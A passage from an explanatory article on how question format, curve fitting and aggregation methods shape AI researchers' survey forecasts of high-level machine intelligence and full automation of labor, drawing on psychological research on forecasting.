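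The 17-year gap between the question formats is large compared with other differences in the survey. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and the pooled date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a shift that attracted much more attention than the format gap.

Even so, a shift similar to the 13-year one appears when the question format is held constant. Both surveys split their respondents evenly between the formats, and Grace and colleagues checked the change among only those who answered in the fixed-probability format. With the most extreme answers excluded, the average date for a 50 percent chance was 12.5 years closer in 2023, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the 37 years in the pooled forecast from 2022.

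The gap matters for comparisons with polls that used only one format. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years in their question about HLMI, as did Baum and colleagues at AGI-09. Both would probably have got later dates if they had asked for probabilities. The 2040 date from Müller and Bostrom's poll is best compared with the fixed-probability half of a later survey, with allowance for the later survey's stricter definition of HLMI.

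### Nearer and more distant events

People give unstable answers even about an event much less remote and strange than machines outperforming humans at everything. The 2023 survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job better and more cheaply than a human.

Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median probability for 2043 was 50 percent. According to Adamczewski, about 85 percent of the other group, who were asked for the year when the probability would reach 50 percent, named 2043 or earlier.

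The gap remained at a high probability. Asked about 2073, the median respondent in the fixed-year group gave a 90 percent chance, and more than a quarter of the group gave 100 percent, so they were clearly not reluctant to use high numbers. Yet more than 85 percent of the fixed-probability group thought the chance would reach 90 percent before 2073.

For full automation of labor, the most distant event in the survey, the two formats can be compared only at 10 percent probability. The median respondent gave it a 10 percent chance within 50 years in the fixed-year format and put the 10 percent date 40 years away in the fixed-probability format. This gap is smaller than the one for HLMI. The fixed-year questions stopped at 50 years, so that format has no 50 percent date to compare with the median of 70 years in the fixed-probability format.

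A fixed-year question can therefore be expected to produce a later forecast than a fixed-probability question, but the size of the difference varies too much between events for any standard correction, such as doubling the wait, to suit them all.

### What random assignment can prove

Respondents were randomly assigned to a format, so the two groups should have held similar opinions about AI. With more than 800 people in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain a doubling of the predicted wait for HLMI, so the format must have caused most of the difference.

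The figures of 30 percent in 20 years and 50 percent in 20 years are the medians of two different groups of people. Nobody answered both versions, so the experiment does not show that any particular person was inconsistent.

Some respondents would therefore have given a different forecast in the other format, and the salesperson question gives a rough minimum for how many. At least 85 percent of the fixed-probability group put the 50 percent date at 2043 or earlier. In the fixed-year group, at least a quarter gave 2043 a chance of 30 percent or less, so at most 75 percent gave it 50 percent or more. Apart from sampling error, then, at least one person in ten would have switched between giving 2043 at least a 50 percent chance and giving it less if asked in the other format. The true share may be much higher, but we can't tell from these figures whether the format changed many forecasts slightly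 or only a few by a large amount.

Asking everyone both questions would show who contradicts themselves, but the first answer would influence the second. A respondent who had just written "20 years" for a 50 percent chance would probably remember it when asked about the chance in 20 years. Some would work out the matching answer, and the gap between the two formats might shrink or vanish even though the format still affected people who saw only one version. Giving each person only one format measures the effect more cleanly but cannot show whether any individual's answers are inconsistent.

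About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered timing questions in 2023 showed a different inconsistency, giving at least one set of probabilities in which the chance fell as time went on. The researchers discarded those answers.

They also discarded sets of fixed-year probabilities that added up to 100 percent if the respondent had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These people had presumably divided 100 percent among the three dates instead of giving the total chance by each one. This mistake makes a forecast look later than the person intended. Someone who means 20 percent in the first decade, 30 percent in the second and 50 percent after that should answer 50 percent for 20 years, but would write 30 percent.

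That mistake is natural only in the fixed-year format, so any cases the researchers missed would have widened the gap. They removed only 117 of nearly 18,000 sets of answers for this reason. Unless they missed many times that number, the mistake can explain only a small part of the gap. Psychologists have proposed other explanations, based on how people judge probabilities and dates.

### Which answer to believe

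None of the surveys shows which format gives the better forecast. In the paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues averaged the two formats because earlier research had found differences between them but gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the 2025 paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also say they do not know whether one is more accurate, and they weight both equally.

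Equal weighting is reasonable when there is no reason to prefer either format, but the average can still be wrong, and the true figure may lie outside the range of 17 to 34 years. The researchers count the effect as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, since a seemingly unimportant change in the question should not change the answer so much. The experiment is weaker evidence about forecasters who have drawn a whole curve and checked it from both directions, because most respondents had not done so. Only 7.6 percent said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive.

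The obvious way to choose between the formats would be to score the forecasts against events. The ten-year questions from the 2016 survey came due in mid-2026, and many of the survey's milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades, are specific enough to judge. Researchers could check whether the fixed-year probabilities matched the share of milestones that were feasible by then, and whether about half of the milestones were feasible by their 50 percent dates.

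Even so, 32 milestones would provide much less evidence than 32 independent trials, because progress in language models, for instance, affects translation, essays and telephone banking at once. If AI advanced faster than most respondents expected, the format that produces earlier dates would look more accurate on nearly every milestone, though it might look less accurate in a decade when progress was slow.

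## Why the two questions get different answers: research on judgement

Two probability curves can differ in their median year or in their spread, which is the distance between early and late dates, such as the years in which a forecaster reaches 10 and 90 percent. If she narrows her curve without changing the median, her 10 percent date moves later and her 90 percent date moves earlier.

Most psychological research on question formats concerns how wide people's probability distributions are. In the 2023 AI survey, the median differed too. People asked to name dates for HLMI gave earlier ones, at both 10 and 50 percent, than the fixed-year answers implied. AI Impacts describes a similar pattern in 2016, when the fixed-year curves were later and a little flatter.

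Several explanations are possible, and they predict different changes in the curve:

| Explanation | Predicted effect on the spread | Predicted effect on the median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who name dates leave too little room for error | Fixed-probability curve too narrow | None |
| People pull probabilities towards the middle of the scale | Fixed-year curve too wide | Small |
| People pay too little attention to the length of the period | Fixed-year curve too wide | Depends on the years in the question |
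| People divide probability evenly among the periods on offer | Depends on the years in the question | Fixed-year median moves towards the middle of those years |
| People asked "when" assume that the event will happen | Fixed-probability curve too narrow | Fixed-probability median too early |

Psychologists developed most of these ideas from questions about trivia, prices and political events, so they apply to AI forecasts only by analogy.

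### Ranges that are too narrow

People who try to give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the right answer usually make it too narrow, an error psychologists call overprecision. Typical questions ask for the weight of a Boeing 787 or the year of Mozart's birth. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) reports that the right answer can fall inside these 90 percent ranges as little as half the time. A fixed-probability question about AI has much the same form, since the dates a person gives for 10 and 90 percent are the ends of an 80 percent range.

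People are less overconfident when they supply the probability instead of the range. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, by Hansson, Juslin and Winman, cites a 1999 study by Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson among the evidence that people often judge probabilities fairly realistically but become extremely overconfident when they have to produce a range. *Subjective Probability Intervals*, by Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), reports two experiments in which people judged how likely it was that a range contained the answer. The overconfidence that appeared when people produced the ranges almost disappeared when they judged the same ranges.

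Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen found the inconsistency within individuals, which the AI surveys could not do. In their 2005 study, *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, people gave ranges for quantities such as the population of Spain, for example at 90 percent confidence. The same people then estimated how often their ranges would contain the right answer and gave much lower figures, such as 50 percent.

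Hansson and colleagues explain the effect with a model they call naïve sampling, in which people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative of all such cases. Suppose someone recalls five cases, drawn at random. The share of them that falls below a given value will be right on average, so she can answer a question about probability without bias. But the range from her lowest case to her highest will contain a sixth random case only 67 percent of the time, even though it covers every case she remembers. This is because the sixth case is equally likely to take any rank among the six, so it has a two in six chance of being the new lowest or highest. Forecasters have no earlier arrivals of AGI to recall, but they might use other technologies or a handful of imagined scenarios in the same way.

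Overprecision can't explain the main result of the AI surveys. It would not shift the median, but the median wait for HLMI in 2023 was 20 years in one format and 40 in the other. It would also lead people who name dates to put the 10 percent date too late, but they put it 5 years away, earlier than the fixed-year group's 10. Overprecision may still make the 90 percent dates too early.

The AI surveys probably reduced overconfidence by asking for each date separately. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes a 2004 experiment by Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, in which people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80 percent range than when they gave its lower and upper ends separately, each with 90 percent confidence. Soll and Klayman suggested that people search for evidence again when they estimate each end.

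Expertise may not reduce overconfidence much. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that experts predict more accurately than novices but also give narrower ranges, so the two groups are often about equally overprecise. Extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback does reduce overconfidence, but AI forecasters lack such practice.

### Comparing the two formats directly

Decision analysts have long had to choose between the two formats when they ask experts about quantities such as costs. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) tested both in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*. In one method, the probability was fixed and people found the matching value by comparison with a probability wheel, a spinner with a marked sector of known size. In the other, the values were fixed and people gave the probabilities, as in a fixed-year question. The fixed-value method performed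 slightly but consistently better. People using it contradicted themselves less, gave more accurate and precise estimates and finished slightly faster, and most people preferred it.

A much larger experiment favoured the other format, though on a different measure. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online for a series of seven surveys, five of them on forecasting. One question asked what a US dollar would be worth in Russian rubles on 31 May 2024. In the fixed-value format, people divided 100 percent among five ranges, from below 80 rubles to 95 or more. In the fixed-probability format, they gave the amounts that the rate had a 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent chance of being at or below.

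The researchers wanted to know which format better identified skilled forecasters. They grouped the questions into sets of six and used Cronbach's alpha to measure how strongly doing well on one question was associated with doing well on the others in its set. Values near 1 mean strong agreement. In the first survey, alpha ranged from 0.54 to 0.71 for fixed probabilities and from 0.06 to 0.50 for fixed values. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed values. Accuracy in the second, third and fourth surveys explained 66 percent of the variation in fixed-probability scores on the first and fifth, but only 17 percent for fixed-value scores.

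These results are compatible with those of Abbas and colleagues, because a format can separate strong forecasters from weak ones well even if it makes everyone's forecasts slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues also scored the two formats by different rules, so their accuracy cannot be compared directly. Their simulations suggest that the fixed-value scores partly explain the weaker results. The scores bunched together when the outcome was unsurprising, and when it was very surprising, only poor forecasters who had given extreme probabilities could get a perfect score, by luck.

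The fixed-probability format also confused more people, according to the abstract of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. Some people gave the five amounts in reverse order. Others entered amounts that rose and then fell like a bell curve, perhaps because they thought each box stood for one part of the range.

Wallsten had also compared the formats in a 2013 conference paper with Tidwell and Moore and in a 2016 article with other colleagues. Grace and colleagues cite both as earlier evidence that the formats produce different forecasts. AI Impacts, however, says it has not seen the bias towards later dates anywhere else. Both statements could be true, since the formats can produce different curves without one always giving higher values.

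### The numbers in the question

The list of periods in a fixed-year question can also influence respondents' answers. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal share for each option. Someone who splits a range into five parts will tend to shift their probabilities towards 20 percent for each, wherever the boundaries lie.

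The HLMI question gave the fixed-year group dates 10, 20 and 40 years away, which create four periods, the last covering everything later, including "never". Dividing the probability equally among these periods would give cumulative probabilities of 25, 50 and 75 percent by the three dates. The fixed-probability group's answers were already close to that. Linear interpolation between its median dates gives 23, 50 and 77 percent. If the fixed-year group held the same opinions, a drift towards equal shares would hardly have changed its answers. Its actual medians were lower at every date, at 10, 30 and 50 percent.

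Another possibility is that people perceive probabilities themselves inaccurately. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) attributes this to noise in how the brain represents them. People usually treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. That would flatten a fixed-year curve, but it would have much less effect near 50 percent and would raise the 10-year answer rather than lower it.

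Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number just seen, could affect either format. The years in a fixed-year question might influence when people expect the event, and percentages such as 10, 50 and 90 might influence how much probability they think each date covers. Schmidt (2019) found that people who gave distributions without anchors were less overconfident, but their estimates were still too high or too low overall. Removing anchors can therefore improve the spread of a forecast without correcting its middle. To measure anchoring in AI forecasts, researchers would have to assign the years at random, for example by asking some people about 10, 20 and 40 years and others about 20, 50 and 100.

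Rounding probably has little influence. Every median in the 2023 HLMI data is a round number, and someone whose true answer was 17 or 23 years might well have written 20. But rounding moves answers in both directions, and it cannot turn 20 years into 40. Some people also say "50 percent" when they mean they have no idea. In the fixed-year format, that habit would have raised the 20-year answer toward 50 percent, yet the answer was only 30 percent.

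Changing the response scale can matter far more for very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cites a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the risk of being struck by lightning. One of the institute's researchers replied that this was a problem with measuring low probabilities and should not be confused with framing in general. The reply seems fair, and a 750,000-fold difference between scales would be surprising for forecasts of 10 to 50 percent.

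The last explanation in the table fits the HLMI figures best. A person asked when HLMI will be 50 percent likely may begin by imagining its arrival and forget the chance that it never comes, whereas a person asked for its probability by 2043 can easily account for that chance by giving a lower number. If the fixed-probability group ignored a 40 percent chance of "never" that the fixed-year group included, multiplying the first group's 23, 50 and 77 percent by 0.6 should roughly give the second group's answers. The results are 14, 30 and 46 percent, close to the actual answers of 10, 30 and 50.

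That calculation was made after the fact, with a figure for "never" chosen to fit. The explanation also fails for the retail salesperson. The median fixed-year respondent gave a 90 percent chance that machines could do that job by 2073, which leaves at most 10 percent for "never", yet the formats still produced clearly different forecasts. Doubt about whether HLMI will ever happen may widen the gap in its forecasts, but something else must be contributing.

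### Three months or six

People can also give nearly the same probability for a short period and a long one. The best-known tests of this come from the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The project won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project recruited thousands of volunteers online and combined their probabilities for geopolitical events, which were generally months to a year away.

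The psychologist Daniel Kahneman expected forecasters to neglect the length of the period. To test this, the project asked one randomly selected group how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and another group how likely it was within six. *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that ordinary forecasters answered 40 percent for three months and 41 percent for six. The superforecasters, volunteers with the best records in the tournament, answered 15 and 24 percent.

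Taken together, the ordinary forecasters' answers leave only one percentage point for the second three months. If the regime survived the first three months, its chance of falling in the next three would be 1 in 60, or less than 2 percent, which is hard to believe when its chance in the first three was 40 percent. The superforecasters' answers imply a corresponding chance of about 11 percent, not far below their 15 percent for the first three months. If the risk stayed constant, a 15 percent chance over three months would become 28 percent over six.

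*Better forecasting* likewise reports that regular forecasters gave about the same probability for a 6-month period as for a 12-month one, while better forecasters tended to notice the difference and adjust.

A similar error could make forecasts for 2030 and 2040 very misleading. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard from January 2027 and gives AGI a 40 percent chance by the end of 2040 should give it about 14 percent by the end of 2030. If a poll asks her only about 2030 and she answers 40 percent because that feels like how strongly she believes AGI will arrive "fairly soon", a constant hazard would imply 83 percent by the end of 2040. The same public could therefore look convinced that AGI is imminent or doubtful about it, depending on whether a poll asked only about 2030 or only about 2040.

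The AI surveys asked each respondent about three dates together, which makes it much easier to notice that the probability should rise with later dates. Any remaining neglect of the time span would have made the 10-year answers too high and the 40-year answers too low. But the fixed-year answers were lower than the fixed-probability answers even at 10 years, so this neglect does not explain the gap. Neglect of the time span is a greater risk when a poll or a journalist asks about only one year.

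### Remedies and the evidence for them

Asking people for the probability of every interval in the full range of possible answers has some of the best experimental support as a treatment for overprecision. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, found that it significantly reduced overprecision in three experiments. They attribute the improvement to the need to consider all the outcomes, including those people would otherwise have ignored.

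Bins do not remove the error entirely. Soll and colleagues used them in three experiments that asked about everyday quantities, such as how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to commute. People's distributions were about as spread out as the real commuting times. The distributions should have been wider, because people also had to allow for not knowing what commuting times in Philadelphia are like. They were aware of this uncertainty but did not know how to include it. AI forecasters may have the same trouble, since they have to allow for both chance events in research and the possibility that their whole picture of AI progress is wrong.

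The choice of bins matters because people tend towards giving each bin an equal share of the probability. *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, a University of Maryland dissertation about questions on when events will happen, tests whether giving people different, randomly chosen dates reduces this problem in group forecasts. The combined forecast was more accurate with these dates, perhaps because people's errors partly cancelled out. Fixed dates worked better for individual forecasters.

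The dissertation also compares formulas for turning a few answers into a whole curve. Gamma curves, which Grace and colleagues fitted to the AI survey answers, matched people's judgements more closely than exponential curves, which assume a constant hazard. But the exponential curves produced more accurate forecasts, probably because the more flexible gamma curves fitted the noise in people's answers. Neither formula was reliable for events that occurred long after the last date in the question. The median answer for the last date in the HLMI question was 50 percent, so the upper half of a typical fixed-year curve comes largely from the formula.

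Researchers could also show people the curve that their answers imply and let them revise it. Van Lenthe (1993), in *A blueprint of ELI*, designed a similar interactive graphical program, which represented a person's beliefs as a probability distribution but displayed the scores that the person would receive for different outcomes. The experiments by Winman, Hansson and Juslin give some indirect support to revision, since people judged a range more realistically when they evaluated it than when they produced it. A forecaster who has written "50 percent by 2045" might reconsider on seeing that her curve gives 85 percent by 2060, though only actual outcomes could show whether her revised forecast was more accurate.

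In a reply printed with *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron doubts that any mathematical correction made to the numbers afterwards would work consistently, because he thinks the problem is psychological. He says that some psychological manipulations might help a lot. He adds that he does not know the literature very well. The uneven gaps in the AI surveys are better evidence that a mathematical correction would not work consistently.

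Researchers who ask each person in both formats can leave time between the two, so that the first answer has less influence on the second. Zhu and colleagues asked people the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys, with the formats reversed. However, news in the meantime can change people's minds. A shorter exercise could ask for both answers at once and invite respondents to reconcile them. That would produce a coherent forecast, but perhaps only because respondents changed whichever number was easier to change.

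Weighting forecasters by coherence takes the idea further by giving more influence to people whose answers fit together. Researchers on the 2023 AI survey applied a crude version when they discarded answers in which the probability fell over time. A finer version would measure how far each person's answers depart from the rules of probability. Such weighting might work partly by selecting for skill with numbers, and Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, set out to investigate how that skill relates to both coherence and calibration. However, coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy on past questions predicted accuracy on others fairly well in the fixed-probability format, so a track record may be a better basis for weights where one exists.

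### A stored curve or an answer made on the spot

These remedies raise the question of whether people have a probability curve before anyone asks for it. If they do, each format measures it with some distortion, which researchers could in principle estimate and remove. If people build an answer only when asked, the 2040 and 2057 results come from two different trains of thought, and there is no earlier curve to recover by averaging them or correcting for distortion.

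Some work fits the stored view. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* attributes people's errors to reading a noisy internal record, and finds that this model fits data on perception and risky choices better than rival models. *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* presents a guess as a compressed summary of a whole distribution. This explains why people dislike guesses that are certain to be right but useless, such as "some country will win the World Cup". In four experiments, models based on this idea accurately predicted how people made and interpreted guesses. On this account, a person who says "2040" may have a whole distribution in mind and be giving a convenient summary of it.

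Other results fit better with the view that people form their answers when asked. The people who gave 90 percent ranges and then rated those ranges as about 50 percent likely to be right did not seem to be consulting one stable opinion. Soll and Klayman suggest that people find new evidence when they consider each end of a range, which would also make the answer depend on what comes to mind at the time. AI forecasts seem especially likely to be formed this way, since few respondents in the 2023 survey had thought a great deal about the subject.

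On an intermediate view, a forecaster could have a real belief that is too vague to determine a single probability curve. Wallsten and Budescu review research on precise and vague probabilities and compare the judgements that people make on the basis of each. A forecaster with a vague opinion might accept any median between 2040 and 2060, and the question's format might determine which part of that range she reports.

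An experiment could test whether people have a stored probability curve or construct an answer when asked, by changing what they have in mind without telling them anything new. Half of a group of AI researchers could list obstacles to HLMI before forecasting it, and the other half could list recent advances. Researchers with a stored curve should give much the same answers after either task, because they already knew what they listed, while those who construct an answer should give later dates after listing obstacles. The same researchers could answer in the other format a few weeks later. If one rule for converting between the formats also predicted their answers about new dates, that would favour a stored curve.

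The 2023 survey already allows a rougher test, because it recorded how much thought respondents had given to the timing of HLMI and assigned the question format at random. If the format only distorts how people report a belief they already hold, the gap between formats should be about as large among people who had thought a great deal about timing as among everyone else. If people form their answers only when asked, the gap should be smaller among those who had thought a great deal. But that group is only about 7.6 percent of the 1,712 people who gave usable HLMI forecasts, or roughly 130 people and 65 per format, and their answers vary so widely that only a large difference would be detectable.

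## How thousands of survey answers become one headline year

The best-known result of the 2023 survey is a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. That year depends on the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to about 1,700 people's answers, how they averaged them, and which of two similar questions they and their readers treat as the main one. The choice of question changes the year most and, at least for HLMI, the type of curve changes it least.

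### Every task or every occupation

One group of respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive, the point at which unaided machines can do "every task" better and more cheaply than people. Another group estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive, the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is "fully automatable" when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Both groups read the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

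The resulting dates are far apart in every survey:

| Year of survey | 50 percent date for HLMI | 50 percent date for FAOL | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 to 2138 | 75 to 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the 2024 survey come from a September 2026 article by Portfolio, a Hungarian news site. Published figures for FAOL in the 2016 survey differ by two years. AI Impacts first gave the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, then moved it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning.

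If occupations consist of tasks, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) implies full automation of labor (FAOL), so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. In the 2023 survey, the combined curve for HLMI reaches 50 percent in 2047, but the curve for FAOL reaches 10 percent in 2037 and 50 percent only in 2116.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL already appears in the raw answers to each question format. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for FAOL. Among people who gave dates, the median wait for a 50 percent chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. By comparison, switching between asking for a year and asking for a probability moved the HLMI date by 17 years.

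The FAOL date also changes more between surveys. It moved about 27 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier over the next year, while the HLMI date moved by one year and then by 13. This is partly because the FAOL curve is much flatter. It takes 79 years to climb from 10 to 50 percent, or about half a percentage point a year, while the HLMI curve takes 20. If respondents became five percentage points more confident of each event, the FAOL date would move roughly ten years earlier and the HLMI date two or three.

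### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. They suggest several possibilities, and the survey's other results allow a rough check on each.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people asked about FAOL could have allowed for a war or an economic collapse. But to explain their 2 percent figure, they would have had to consider such a disruption almost inevitable. Suppose that, without disruption, FAOL has at least the 30 percent chance within 20 years that respondents gave HLMI. For its overall chance to be only 2 percent, the chance of avoiding disruption for those 20 years could be no more than 2/30, or about 7 percent. Medians from two groups can't be combined exactly in this way, but it is hard to believe that the typical AI researcher saw a 93 percent chance of a major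 disruption to science by 2043.

The two groups also answered different questions beforehand. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could fully automate the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Respondents in the HLMI group each considered four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or imitating a Taylor Swift song. Most of the 39 tasks were less than ten years away in the combined forecasts.

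The HLMI group may not have thought about the hardest tasks. The combined forecast gave AI a 50 percent chance of solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. That is three years later than the date for HLMI, which supposedly covers every task. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because such a problem may be beyond human workers too, and most of the people who dated HLMI had not been asked about it. AI Impacts assigned the tasks at random, so it could use its existing data to check whether people who got harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI.

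Respondents may also have understood "task" more narrowly than the researchers intended, perhaps picturing only mental work, but thought of physical work when asked about occupations. The occupations they expected to be automated last give this idea little support. The most common categories were computer and mathematical work (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Of these, only healthcare involves much manual skill. However, computer scientists may have named jobs they knew, and these five categories account for only 312 answers from a group of 774 people.

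The same list fits better with another narrow reading, in which a task is short and well specified. Managers and scientists also have to decide what needs doing, so someone could expect machines to handle every such task long before they could replace either.

Finally, respondents may have read "full automation of labor" as an economy that no longer employs people, and dated that instead of the point at which full automation becomes possible. They don't seem to have been thinking about adoption throughout, since they would presumably have given late dates for single occupations too. Among respondents asked for probabilities, the median answer was a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job within 20 years. Respondents could still have started thinking about adoption when they reached the last question, on full automation.

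The influence of examples and a narrow reading of "task" seem more plausible explanations than an expected disruption, and several causes may have combined. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the definition, the preceding questions and the assumption about disruption separately, but the 2023 survey changed all three at once. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the 2024 survey still find the size of the gap unclear, though they think the different definitions and questions may contribute.

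### The date that people quote

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* openly describes its headline forecast of 2059 as "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL), a question it calls conceptually similar.

People who cite the surveys mostly leave FAOL out without saying so. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but the lopsided split suggests a real preference for the earlier date.

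The surveys also reach many people outside research, so the choice matters there too. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the first survey was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017. The paper on the 2023 survey appeared in a journal two years after the survey, and PYMNTS ran the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The headline gives the HLMI date but omits the 50 percent, and "could" is compatible with almost any probability.

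VentureBeat kept the probability in its headline, which reported a 50 percent chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. The article gives HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, but for occupations it gives only the 10 percent date, 2037. A reader who remembers only the years will think the researchers expect machines to master every occupation in 2037 and every task ten years later. The survey found the opposite order, with every task mastered before every occupation.

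### A curve through three points

Each respondent gave only three points, while a published forecast needs a probability for every year. In all the surveys up to 2023, the researchers filled in the rest with a gamma distribution, a standard formula for waiting times. The chance of arrival at time t is proportional to

t^(k−1) × exp(−t/θ)

The shape k determines whether the curve has a peak, and the scale θ sets how many years it spreads over. When k is 1, the hazard is constant. When k is larger, the probability of arrival in a given year starts low, rises to a peak and then declines slowly.

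A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's dates but usually not three. Suppose a respondent puts the 10, 50 and 90 percent dates for FAOL 40, 70 and 100 years away, which were the median answers in 2023. A gamma curve with k = 6.5 and θ = 11.35 matches the first two dates, but it gives only 83 percent at 100 years and reaches 90 percent at 112 years. It misses the third date because the respondent's dates are evenly spaced, while a gamma curve always has a longer tail on the late side.

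The researchers chose the curve that minimised the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski found that when this method could not match all three points, it tended to match two closely and miss the third, which was always the 10 or the 90 percent point. He judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15 percent of the answers. In one case, a respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

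That change barely affects a squared difference, because 90 and 99.98 are only about ten points apart. Adamczewski recommends measuring error with log loss instead, which penalises misses near 0 and 100 percent much more heavily. He also replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points exactly. He designed these curves himself and keeps the mathematics private, but he published the fitted results so that others can check his analysis.

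Neither change made much difference to the group forecast. Adamczewski tried many variations, including other standard formulas, and none had a dramatic effect. He doesn't fully understand why errors that looked systematic matter so little, but most of the original fits were acceptable. So a gamma curve can fit one person's answers badly and still be good enough for an average of hundreds.

Even with better fitting, the analysis cannot represent a respondent's doubt that the event will ever happen. A gamma curve, like any ordinary distribution over years, always rises towards 100 percent, so the analysis treats every respondent as eventually certain that the event will happen.

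This matters most when a respondent's answers stop at a low probability. The median respondent in the fixed-year format gave FAOL a 0 percent chance within 10 years, 2 percent within 20 and 10 percent within 50. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 fits those answers well and puts the 50 percent date 158 years away, in 2181. A curve that levels off at 20 percent fits them equally well but has no 50 percent date, so the 2181 date depends on the formula's assumption of a gamma curve.

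The 50 percent date for HLMI is fairly safe from this problem, because 2047 is well within the years respondents considered. The FAOL date of 2116 is 43 years after the last year in the fixed-year questions, so it partly reflects the researchers' formula.

### Three forecasters and four ways to combine them

Suppose three forecasters each assume a constant hazard, and their median years are 4, 18 and 73 years away. For a forecaster whose median is m years away, the probability of arrival within t years is

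F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Grace and colleagues combine the responses by averaging the probabilities for each year. The three forecasters give probabilities of 93, 44 and 13 percent for arrival within 15 years. These average 50 percent, so the group's median is about 15 years. The median of the forecasters' own medians is 18 years, and the mean of those medians is 32. Using the geometric mean of their odds instead gives a group median of 14 years.

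The early and late dates differ much more than the medians:

| Rule | 10 percent date | 50 percent date | 90 percent date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average the probabilities for each year | 1.5 years | 15 years | 129 years |
| Take the median forecaster | 2.7 years | 18 years | 60 years |
| Average the years for each probability | 4.8 years | 32 years | 105 years |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.5 years | 14 years | 37 years |

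Averaging probabilities produces a very wide forecast. The forecaster who expects the earliest date supplies nearly all of the early probability, and the one who expects the latest date keeps the average below 90 percent for more than a century. The median rule follows the forecaster in the middle, however extreme those two are. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data for HLMI, FAOL and four single occupations. The median forecast is always more concentrated than the averaged one, giving a lower probability by early years and a higher one by later years.

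Averaging the years works tolerably for three people whose medians all fall within a lifetime, but in the survey a few enormous answers would dominate the average.

An advantage of the median is that researchers get the same result whether they take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had not found a proof. There is a short one for an odd number of people whose curves rise continuously. The median probability for 2050 is at least 40 percent exactly when most people give 2050 at least 40 percent. Because their curves only rise, these are the same people whose 40 percent date is 2050 or earlier, so the median 40 percent date is also 2050 or earlier. The argument works for any year and any probability.

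### Odds, and why certainty breaks them

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 75 percent is odds of 3 to 1. To find the geometric mean of the odds, a researcher multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of people. The researcher then converts the result to a probability.

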